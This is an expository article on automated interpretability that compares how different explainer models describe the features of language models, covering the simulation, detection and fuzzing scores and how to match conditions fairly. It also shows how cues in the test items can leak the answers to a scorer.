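# Comparing natural-language explanations of neural features written by different explainer models

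## How a feature gets an explanation and a score

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe in words what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. People first wrote these descriptions by hand, but that is impractical for so many parts. Even GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, and researchers now sort the activity of newer models into hundreds of thousands or millions of learned features. The automated process involves up to three models. The *subject model* is the network under study. The *explainer* is a language model that writes a sentence or two about one part of the subject model. The *scorer*, which may be the same model as the explainer, predicts that part's behaviour from the explanation alone, and the accuracy of its predictions is the explanation's score.

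### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) locates neurons in the wide middle part of a layer's feed-forward block and counts a neuron as active at a token when its value is above zero. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so no short description covers everything such a neuron responds to.

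Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to that problem. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activation vector z as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed direction with as many numbers as z, each f is the strength of that direction at the current token, and b is a constant. The SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had dictionaries of at least 16,000 directions, but only a few dozen directions had nonzero strengths at a typical token. *Feature* can mean a neuron or a dictionary direction, as long as it is treated as one unit to explain.

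Suppose one such feature is active on the names of currencies. To find that out, a researcher runs the subject model over a large body of text and records the feature's activation at every token. For the eight words of "Banks swapped yen for dollars as prices rose" the record might be 0, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. A passage with any value above zero is an *activating example*. Such passages are rare, since most SAE features are active in less than a thousandth of the text. They also vary in strength. The highest values for the currency feature might all come from tables of euro exchange rates, with pesos and rupees much further down, so researchers often divide the activating examples into ten bands by strength and draw from each.

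### Two kinds of explainer

A *prompted explainer* receives a text prompt containing a set of activating examples with the active tokens marked, as in "Banks swapped «yen» for «dollars» as prices rose", and an instruction to describe the common pattern briefly. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the activation strengths listed after every example. The prompt does not include the direction d, so the explainer's only information about the feature comes from the chosen examples. Some recent systems make more than one attempt. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, an agent proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and tests them on new prompts before settling on a description.

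An *activation-reading explainer* gets the feature's direction and no examples. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ask the explainer what kind of input activates a given direction at a given layer of the subject. At the embedding layer, which normally turns each token of the prompt into a vector, they replace one token's vector with the feature's. The explainer processes it as if it were a word in the question and answers in text. For a direction that is active on Tokyo, NYC and Paris, a good answer is "city names". If the explainer's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the subject's, a learned matrix converts the feature's vector to the explainer's size.

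Without training, this method works badly. Its untrained form, SelfIE, is sensitive to the size of the inserted vector, so Li and colleagues tried five multiples of it, from 1 to 50, and kept the best explanation for each feature. Even then, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of its own features averaged 40 out of 100 when a judging model scored their similarity to reference descriptions. Training Llama on existing descriptions of other features raised the average to 76.

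The two kinds of explainer can go wrong in different ways. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compared them on features from the part of a vision-language model that processes pictures. The model was shown either the five pictures that activated a feature most, or a blank white picture while the feature's vector was added to the model's activations. For one feature, the pictures led to a description of a bird on a branch among blossoms, while the vector led to a description of thin, tangled branches. The bird kept appearing near what the feature responded to, and the explainer mistook it for part of what the feature represents. Explanations from pictures still scored higher overall. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.72 or 0.79 for Google's Gemma 3, depending on how the active region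 was highlighted, compared with 0.68 for explanations from the vector. Using both sources together raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.84.

### Simulation

The oldest score in common use comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer, with GPT-2 XL as the subject. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the subject and picked the five with the highest activation for each neuron. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the neuron. The scorer then used the description to predict, or *simulate*, the neuron's activation at each token of new excerpts.

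The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

The sums run over tokens t, and ā and s̄ are averages. A value of 1 means the two series rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive constant does not change the value.

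On the sentence about banks, the explanation "names of currencies" should lead the scorer to predict activity only on *yen* and *dollars*, which gives r = 1. An over-broad explanation, "words to do with money", also covers *banks* and *prices*, and r falls to 0.58. An over-narrow one, "dollars and euros", leaves out *yen* and gives 0.65. Adding the five tokens of "The yen fell on Tuesday" to these eight reverses the order of the broad and narrow explanations. The only money word in the second sentence is the currency, so the broad explanation causes no errors there and its score over all thirteen tokens rises to 0.69. The narrow explanation leaves out *yen* again, and its score drops to 0.53.

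GPT-4's explanations of real neurons mostly scored poorly. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. One reason for the low scores is that many neurons have no short description. The choice of test excerpts also affected the scores. Neurons are active so seldom that random text may contain no activity to predict, so the team also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts.

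The team used correlation as a substitute for a more demanding test. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that the team's gold standard was to replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones in the subject model as it ran, and measure how much the model's next-token predictions changed. An explanation scores 1 on that test if the predictions do not change, and 0 if the simulated values do no better than the neuron's average activation. The test took too much computation to use widely, and correlation tracked its results reasonably well.

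### Detection

In a July 2024 post, the open-source research group EleutherAI proposed treating an explanation as a classifier that sorts passages into those on which the feature is active and those on which it is not. *Recall* is the share of active passages that the explanation matches, and *precision* is the share of matched passages that are active. In EleutherAI's example, a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has the reverse. The group argued that simulation favors recall, since a scorer that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

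*Detection* uses the classifier directly. The scorer reads the explanation and a few passages, then marks each passage 1 if it predicts that the passage activates the feature and 0 if not. Here are ten invented passages for the currency feature, with the answers a scorer might give under each of the three explanations.

| Passage | Feature active? | "Names of currencies" | "Words to do with money" | "Dollars and euros" |
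|---|---|---|---|---|
| She paid forty euros for the ticket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The yen fell on Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| He sent home pesos every month | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten dollars bought them lunch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A loaf now costs ninety rupees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The bank raised its mortgage rate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Her invoice arrived a week late | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add a pound of flour and stir | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
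| The river froze in early December | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He tuned the piano before the concert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual way to turn such answers into a score is *balanced accuracy*, for which Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts features and their explanations, gives this formula:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (active passages answered correctly / all active passages + inactive passages answered correctly / all inactive passages)

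"Names of currencies" correctly classifies all five active passages and four of the five inactive ones, missing only the pound of flour, so it scores ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.90. "Words to do with money" has perfect recall but a precision of five in seven, and scores ½ × (1 + 0.6) = 0.80. "Dollars and euros" produces no false positives but identifies only two of the active passages, so it scores ½ × (0.4 + 1) = 0.70. If the mortgage and invoice passages had been replaced with two more about rivers and pianos, the over-broad "Words to do with money" would have scored 1.

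With five passages of each sort, plain accuracy would give the same figures, but the groups are often unequal. EleutherAI's post used 50 active and 20 inactive passages per feature, so a scorer that always answers 1 would be right 71% of the time, though its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

Some studies instead report the *AUC* (short for AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. It requires a graded answer from the scorer, such as the probability it assigns to 1. For example, under "names of currencies", the scorer might give 0.88 to the flour passage, which is inactive, and 0.85 to the rupee passage, which is active. If the other four active passages get more than 0.9 and the other four inactive ones get close to 0, 24 of the 25 possible pairs are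 in the right order and the AUC is 0.96. The same answers give a balanced accuracy of 0.90 at a threshold of 0.5, so an AUC from one study is not directly comparable with a balanced accuracy from another.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing*, EleutherAI's other main score, requires the scorer to know which word in a passage activates the feature, which detection does not. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For the currency feature, the marking is correct in "The «yen» fell on Tuesday" but not in "The river «froze» in early December". The score is again balanced accuracy.

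In this example, the currency names are marked in the table's five active passages, and one random word is marked in each of the five inactive passages (*raised*, *arrived*, *flour*, *river* and *piano*). "Names of currencies" now scores 1, because the word *pound* is no longer marked. The over-broad "words to do with money" also scores 1, because none of the random words has to do with money. The over-narrow explanation still excludes the yen, the pesos and the rupees, so it stays at 0.70. If *invoice* had been one of the randomly marked words, the over-broad explanation would have scored 0.90.

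The name covers two slightly different tests. EleutherAI's 2024 post put the wrong marks on inactive tokens inside activating passages, while Neuronpedia's version puts them in passages where the feature is not active at all.

An explanation can be too narrow or too vague, depending on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, and also to "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, its explanation left out "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing. With examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the explanation scored 0.93 and 0.95. For another feature, the wider range made the explanation worse. The strongest examples produced a description of food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while the mixed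 examples produced a vague remark about prepositions, articles and possession that scored 0.54 and 0.57, barely above the 0.51 typical of a random explanation.

The scores can also differ widely for the same explanation. One explanation in the same study, about verbs that link a subject to further information, reached 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it named the right kind of word but did not help identify which sentences activated the feature. Another, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which part of the address was active. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Human ratings agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59), though these results do not make fuzzing the true measure.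 An explainer can therefore lead on one score and trail on another without either result being a mistake.

Much of the newer scores' appeal is that they are cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $18,700 if the scorer has to write out a value for every token. Its cheapest form would cost $3,600, but it needs token probabilities that the sellers of closed models do not provide.

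All three scores depend only on what activates a feature, but some features are easier to explain by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the subject more likely to produce words about reputation and had no simple description in terms of input. They devised a separate *intervention score* for such cases, which tests whether an explanation fits the text that the subject generates when someone alters the feature's strength.

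### Why the explainer is usually another model

A table in the survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists each study's subject model alongside whatever wrote the descriptions. GPT-4 describes GPT-2 XL, GPT-4o-mini describes Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini Flash describes Gemma 2 9B, and no model describes itself. An explainer that is a different model from its subject is a *foreign explainer*, and it is the natural choice when the explainer is prompted. The explainer must follow instructions and find a pattern across dozens of fragments. Better models do this better on average, and GPT-2 XL could not do it for its own features. The best explainers are poor subjects because they are closed models, and outsiders can send them text but cannot record their activations. Because the examples are plain text, the same explainer can be used for any subject.

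By contrast, the obvious first choice for an activation-reading explainer is the subject model or a copy of it, because a model can take in its own vectors without any conversion. A different model needs an extra mechanism to convert them.

Whichever kind it is, the explainer is one component among several. The whole arrangement that produces a score is the *pipeline*, and two studies can differ in any part of it:

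- The corpus. On ten million tokens from the web collection RedPajama-v2, 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B were never active, and so had nothing to explain. On the Pile, another collection, the figure was 1%.
- The activating examples: how many, how long, and whether from the top of the range or all of it.
- The explainer, and whether it reads text or a vector.
- The prompt. Lee and colleagues replaced OpenAI's token-by-token list with the plain text and a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average simulation score on random neurons went from 0.096 to 0.125; with GPT-4 the change made no significant difference.
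- The scorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B did, although the two models' detection and fuzzing scores were similar.
- The metric. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tabulates thirteen variants from studies of language and vision models, among them recall alone, precision alone, several kinds of correlation and AUC.
- The test items, meaning the number of active and inactive passages, the strength of the active ones, how closely the inactive ones resemble them, and, for fuzzing, where the wrong marks go.

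## Stating the question and matching the conditions

"Which explainer is better?" can mean three things, and an experiment that settles one of them may leave the others open.

Researchers can compare explainer models to answer different questions. In a *same-evidence comparison*, two explainers see the same passages for the same features, and the researcher tests their skill by asking which writes the better explanations. A *pipeline comparison* is for practical decisions. Someone who needs labels for a million features wants the best labels for the money, regardless of whether their quality comes from the explainer, the prompt or the choice of examples. An *own-model comparison* tests self-knowledge, meaning whether a model explains its own features better because they are its own.

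The answers can conflict. In its July 2024 post, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One pass with Claude costs about as much as six with Llama, so an explainer that does worse on the same evidence might still do better if it gets six attempts at each feature. Likewise, a model that explains its own features better than another model does may just be better at writing explanations, in which case it will also do better on other models' features.

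### What to hold fixed

In a same-evidence comparison, only the explainer should change. In a pipeline comparison, the features, budget and test stay the same, and each pipeline's designers can choose the rest. An own-model comparison follows the middle column of this table separately for each subject model. It also needs a second subject model, for reasons given at the end of the section.

| Condition | Same-evidence comparison | Pipeline comparison |
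|---|---|---|
| Features | The same list, drawn without regard to either explainer's scores | The same list, with failures counted and not dropped |
| Corpus | The same text | Free choice |
| Number and choice of examples | The same passages in the same order | Free choice, including none, but never the test passages |
| Highlighting | The same marks and activation values | Free choice |
| Prompt | The same wording, then a second run with wording tuned to each explainer | The best wording for each, after equal effort at tuning |
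| Length limit | The same maximum | The same maximum |
| Sampling and attempts | The same randomness setting, number of attempts and rule for picking one | Free choice, with every attempt charged to the budget |
| Training data | For trained explainers, the same amount and quality | Free choice, with the cost of the data included |
| Compute | Reported, since a larger model necessarily uses more | The same budget |
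| Scorer | The same model, prompt and metric | The same |
| Test items | The same passages, none of them seen by an explainer | The same |

This list is longer than the Minimum Reporting Checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which studied how far scores depend on the pipeline. The checklist requires the corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, the number of independent draws of examples, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It has no entry for the scorer. In the paper's own experiments, Gemini Flash graded every explanation, whether Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini had written it.

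The list of features is easy to get wrong because it depends on other choices, such as the text sample and the number of examples required per feature. For an SAE on the small model Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found at least one activating example for 258 features in a sample of the Pile, but for only 215 in a sample of Wikipedia. On the larger Apertus-8B, requiring exactly ten activating examples per feature cut the number of features by 51%. If each explainer's average covers only the features its own pipeline could handle, the two averages describe different sets of features. The simplest fix is to compare scores on the features both pipelines could handle and report how many features each pipeline lost.

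Researchers can also change the features unintentionally when they change the explainer. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained activation-reading explainers from three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and measured how often a judging model found that their explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's. With 12,000 training pairs each, and features from about a quarter of the way through each model, agreement was 19.6% for the 1-billion-parameter explainer, 32.9% for the 4-billion one and 48.1% for the 27-billion one. Each explainer described features from its own model's SAE, and the researchers acknowledge that differences between the sets of features may account for part of the trend.

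Training matters even more for explainers that read activations. The 27-billion-parameter model's agreement on the same test rose from 1.6% before training to 36.4% after training on 1,500 pairs of features and explanations, and to 52.3% after 48,000. Comparing a trained explainer of this kind with an untrained one therefore mostly measures the effect of training.

For prompted explainers, Paulo and colleagues varied several conditions one at a time, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. Showing ten examples instead of forty lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.73 and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.71. Taking examples only from the top of the activation range, instead of the whole range, lowered the fuzzing score from 0.77 to 0.73. Leaving out the activation strengths, or asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering, changed neither median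 by more than 0.01. They also note that none of their scores accounts for an explanation's length, although they think shorter explanations are generally more useful. Without a common length limit, an explainer can score higher by listing more cases.

The comparison needs a written procedure for choosing test items, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides one. It draws the examples for explaining and testing from separate articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. The explainer receives up to ten of a feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The test uses up to 50 active passages from across that range and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version instead uses inactive passages on which a similar feature is active. The paper's two explainers, from the Qwen and Mistral families, score each other's explanations. This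 avoids self-grading, but it would be a poor way to rank the two, because the scorer changes whenever the explainer does.

Studies can use the same metric but compute it differently. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) specifies that the simulation score in OpenAI's released code is a single correlation over the pooled tokens of all the test passages. A study that averages per-passage correlations instead will get different numbers from the same predictions.

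### Explainer size

EleutherAI's comparison of explainers is close to a same-evidence design. The first version, in the July 2024 post, used features from an SAE for GPT-2. Each model explained 350 features, one of the researchers explained 35 by hand, and a set of random explanations served as a floor. Better models wrote better explanations. The version in Paulo and colleagues used features from Gemma 2 9B and gives these median scores:

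| Source of the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The small Llama scores 0.06 lower than the large one on fuzzing and 0.04 lower on detection, while the large one and Claude score almost the same. Paulo and colleagues conclude that a larger explainer helps, but that the benefit tends to level off. The human explanations, which cover only 100 features, score no higher than the two large models' on fuzzing or detection, but they do score higher on simulation, also measured on 100 features. So the tie between Claude and the large Llama might reflect equal skill or a limit on what fuzzing and detection can measure. EleutherAI had already warned in its post that people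 do not always write with high fuzzing and detection scores in mind, and that explanations people find good might need different metrics.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, the researchers developed their prompt with Llama 70B and say that Claude might have done better with a prompt optimised for it. Second, in a separate table in the same paper, which varies the scorer and keeps the explanations fixed, Llama 8B's fuzzing and detection results as a scorer are identical, down to the quartiles, to its results as an explainer. The 70B model's results also match, but that is expected because it was the usual choice for both jobs. The 8B model was not, so perhaps it both wrote and graded the explanations in one of the runs, or perhaps someone copied a row. Until that is resolved, the 0.06 difference is weak evidence about explainers, though the earlier post supports the direction.

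Even taken at face value, that gap is small enough that differences in other conditions could produce a similar one. Giving one explainer forty examples and the other ten could produce half of the gap even if both explainers were the same model.

As a comparison of pipelines, the table supports using Llama 70B, which matches Claude at a fraction of the price. The table provides no evidence on the own-model question because the subject model, Gemma 2 9B, is not one of the explainers.

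### When the same prompt is unfair

One prompt can suit one model better than another, so giving every explainer the same prompt may not make the comparison fair. Lee and colleagues found that rewording OpenAI's prompt helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, and they tried five formats with both models. The simulation scores below are averages for random GPT-2 XL neurons. The ratings come from five of the researchers, who rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

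| What the explainer sees | GPT-3.5, simulation | GPT-4, simulation | GPT-3.5, rating | GPT-4, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's list of tokens and activations | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Plain text, then a list of the active tokens | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Text with brackets around the active tokens | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
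| Brackets, list and activation values | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With OpenAI's format, GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 0.025 on simulation, several times the standard errors, and by almost one point in the ratings. With plain text and a list, the simulation scores are level and the gap in the ratings shrinks to 0.09. Either prompt alone would have met the rule that both explainers get the same wording, but the two would have led to different conclusions. GPT-3.5 evidently had trouble with the layout of the original prompt, and part of GPT-4's apparent lead at finding patterns came from handling that layout better.

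The plain-text prompt averages 959 tokens, compared with 2,338 for the original. Running all five formats on a thousand neurons cost about $2.50 with GPT-3.5 and $200 with GPT-4. For random neurons, GPT-4 did not improve the simulation score once the prompt suited GPT-3.5.

The study was designed to compare prompts, and it matches explainers less carefully. GPT-3.5 explained 20 neurons per layer and GPT-4 only 10. The researchers also tested "interpretable" neurons, those that scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's published results. Those results came from GPT-4 with the original prompt, so the selection favoured that combination. The original prompt was GPT-4's best on these neurons, but its advantage disappeared on random ones. On the same group, GPT-3.5 had higher simulation scores than GPT-4 under all five prompts, while human raters, who saw neurons from that group, rated GPT-4 higher under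 all five. The scorer was also a GPT-3.5 model, which may partly explain the difference.

A comparison should run every explainer with every prompt and report all the scores. If there is room for only one score per explainer, it should come from the prompt that worked best for that explainer on a separate set of features. Choosing the best prompt on the test features would favor whichever explainer was tried with more prompts.

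### When one explainer needs no examples

Some conditions cannot be matched. For example, it makes no sense to give an explainer that reads activations the same forty passages as one that reads text. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Self-explaining SAE features*. They adapted SelfIE, which needs no training, to have Gemma 2B explain its own SAE features, and compared its explanations with the labels on Neuronpedia, which GPT-3.5 had written after reading a few top-activating examples. They called this "not a fully fair comparison" because GPT-3.5 was already a weak explainer by the standards of the time.

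The explainers differed in more than age. Gemma received a vector as input, while GPT-3.5 received text. Gemma also made 32 attempts per feature, with the researchers inserting the direction at a different strength each time. Inserting it too weakly produced contradictory answers, and inserting it too strongly produced empty phrases that would fit any word. The researchers then removed cases in which an internal measure suggested that self-explanation had failed, but they didn't filter the GPT-3.5 labels this way.

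The measure of success was not neutral either, because it used one competitor's answer as the reference for the other. Llama 70B judged whether Gemma's explanations agreed with the Neuronpedia label. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 explanations, and about 54% with the three that an automatic ranking preferred. Since a disagreement could be due to an error on either side, the researchers judged 100 features on which the two disagreed by hand, under two standards.

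| Judgement on the 100 disagreements | Forgiving standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the GPT-3.5 label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both are correct, but the right self-explanation is outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-explanation wins by 33 to 9 under the forgiving standard but loses by 20 to 21 under the strict one. The difference comes from features such as one that activates most strongly on the word "compile". GPT-3.5 gave the word itself in its label, whereas Gemma described what compiling means. Whether Gemma's label counts as correct depends on what the label is for. Someone searching for text that activates the feature needs the word itself, but the meaning may be enough for someone trying to understand what the model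 represents.

The study is best read as a rough comparison of pipelines. It shows that a 2-billion-parameter model with no access to examples could produce labels of roughly similar quality to those from a cheap prompted pipeline of 2024, but with different mistakes. Kharlapenko and colleagues were not confident that anyone should prefer the method, and suggested reading both labels. A firmer comparison of pipelines should test the method against the best prompted explainer that the same budget allows.

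The other two questions would need new runs. To compare Gemma with GPT-3.5 on the same evidence, a researcher would show Gemma the text examples that GPT-3.5 saw. To test whether it matters that the features are Gemma's own, a researcher would insert the same directions into a different model and allow it as many attempts as Gemma had. Kharlapenko and colleagues did neither, so their result is not evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves.

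### Isolating the own-model advantage

A test for an own-model advantage needs a *crossed design*, in which models A and B each explain both models' features, to rule out two alternatives. If A explains its own features better than B explains them, A may be better at explaining in general. If A explains its own features better than it explains B's, A's features may be easier to explain.

Write S(X,Y) for the average score of explainer X on the features of subject Y. Then:

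own-model advantage = ½ × {[S(A,A) − S(B,A)] + [S(B,B) − S(A,B)]}

Each square bracket compares the two explainers on one subject's features, with the subject's own model first. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| | A's features | B's features |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Explainer B | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A beats B by 0.05 on both A's features and B's features. Each model's lead over the other on its own features is therefore 0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. These cancel, so the own-model advantage is zero and A is just the better explainer. A study that tested only A's features might wrongly report that A has privileged access to its own workings.

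The formula works because general differences cancel. Suppose every score is the sum of the explainer's skill g, the ease e of the subject's features, and a bonus h when explainer and subject are the same model. Then:

S(A,A) − S(B,A) = (g_A + e_A + h) − (g_B + e_A) = g_A − g_B + h

S(B,B) − S(A,B) = (g_B + e_B + h) − (g_A + e_B) = g_B − g_A + h

Adding the two lines cancels the difference in skill and leaves 2h, so half the sum is the bonus, h. If the two models have different bonuses, half the sum is their average. The ease of the features cancels within each line, so A's features need not resemble B's, as long as both explainers are given the same features and test items within each subject.

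A model can have an own-model advantage even when another model explains its features better. If B scored 0.56 on its own features instead of 0.53, the advantage would be ½ × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.015, but A would still be the better choice for labeling B's features.

The weak point is the assumption that explainer skill and feature difficulty contribute additively to the score. Suppose B's features are so hard to describe that every explainer scores close to chance on them, with A at 0.53 and B at 0.52, while on A's features A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.55. The result is ½ × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.02, although neither model has any special knowledge of its own features. A is the better explainer, but its advantage nearly disappears on B's features because all scores there are close to chance. Adding foreign explainers of varying strength would show whether the gaps between them also shrink on B's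 features.

Published comparisons often don't test every explainer on every subject model's features. Meng and colleagues used a learned conversion to feed features from the two smaller Gemma models into their 27-billion-parameter explainer. On the 1-billion model's features, the large explainer reached 18.2% agreement, against 17.6% for the explainer built from the 1-billion model itself. On the 4-billion model's features, the large explainer reached 32.8%, against 37.6% for the explainer built from the 4-billion model. The team did not test the small explainers on the 27-billion model's features. The large explainer was also trained on 48,000 features of its own SAE, while each small one was trained on 24,000 features of the SAE being tested. The 4-billion explainer's lead of 4.8 points could therefore come from explaining its own model's features, from training on the tested SAE, or from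 information that the large explainer lost in the conversion.

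## Checking that the score depends on the explanation

Giving two explainers the same test items makes their scores comparable, but the items may still be poor tests of an explanation. How a pipeline crops its passages, marks tokens and orders the examples can reveal the right answers. An *explanation-free rule* answers from these cues without using the explanation or the words of the passage. If such a rule scores as well as a language model that has the explanation, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

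### Answers hidden in the test items

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, an October 2026 preprint by Xupeng Chen, measures these cues in several public pipelines. The largest dataset comes from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of past fuzzing runs. Chen took 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. These features had 1,001 stored runs in total. The scorer was Gemini 2.0 Flash in half of the runs and Llama 3.1 70B in all but one of the rest.

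Neuronpedia cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the strongest token is the ninth in 91.3% of these passages. In the inactive passages, the marks are almost never on the ninth token. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark therefore has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had the explanations.

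The number of marks also reveals whether a passage is activating. In an activating passage, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, which comes to 1.9 marks on average. In an inactive passage, it places as many marks as the activating passages have active tokens on average, rounded up. That count includes weakly active tokens, so inactive passages get more marks, 3.6 on average. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

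Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions were random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The count rule's result is more certain because it does not depend on the positions.

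Other pipelines have different cues. The last row of this table gives correlations, and the others give balanced accuracy.

| Pipeline | Cue | Explanation-free rule | Scorer with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Mark on the ninth token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, newer runs on Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
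| Delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring software | One position that has a mark in every inactive passage | 0.978 | Not measured |
| OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL | The five strongest passages come first | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma row covers only 27 runs on 12 features. Those runs use longer passages in which the strongest token can appear anywhere, which removes the position cue but leaves the count cue. The scorer in the OpenAI row was GPT-4, which was never shown the order of the passages, so the 0.227 is evidence about the data, not about how GPT-4 made its predictions.

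Chen also found that, for each feature, delphi shows the explainer 10 of the 50 passages it draws for the test. This matters when comparing a prompted explainer with an activation-reading one, because the prompted explainer can score higher by repeating details of passages that reappear in the test, while the activation-reading explainer never sees those passages.

Even without such leaks, two fuzzing scores can mean different things. Suppose a scorer ignores the marks and answers yes exactly when the passage contains something that fits the explanation. On Neuronpedia's items, where all the wrong marks are in inactive passages, its balanced accuracy is 1. On items like those in EleutherAI's 2024 post, where the wrong marks are in activating passages, it answers yes every time and scores 0.5. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)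 mixes the two designs. Half of its items are activating passages with correct marks, a quarter are activating passages with wrong marks, and a quarter are inactive passages with random marks. The same scorer would get half of the wrongly marked items right, for a score of ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75.

### How far the marks alone can go

A researcher can calculate the best possible score for a rule based on the marks before running any scorer. Let p₊(s) be the share of correct items with mark pattern s, and p₋(s) the share of incorrect items with that pattern. The *total variation distance* between them is

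TV = ½ × Σ |p₊(s) − p₋(s)|

and no rule that uses only the marks can do better than

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

Here is an invented case in which the pattern is simply the number of marks.

| Number of marks | Activating passages | Inactive passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.7, so the limit is 0.85. The rule that reaches this limit labels a passage as activating if its count is more common among activating passages, here one or two marks. It is right on nine of the ten activating passages and eight of the ten inactive ones, which gives ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

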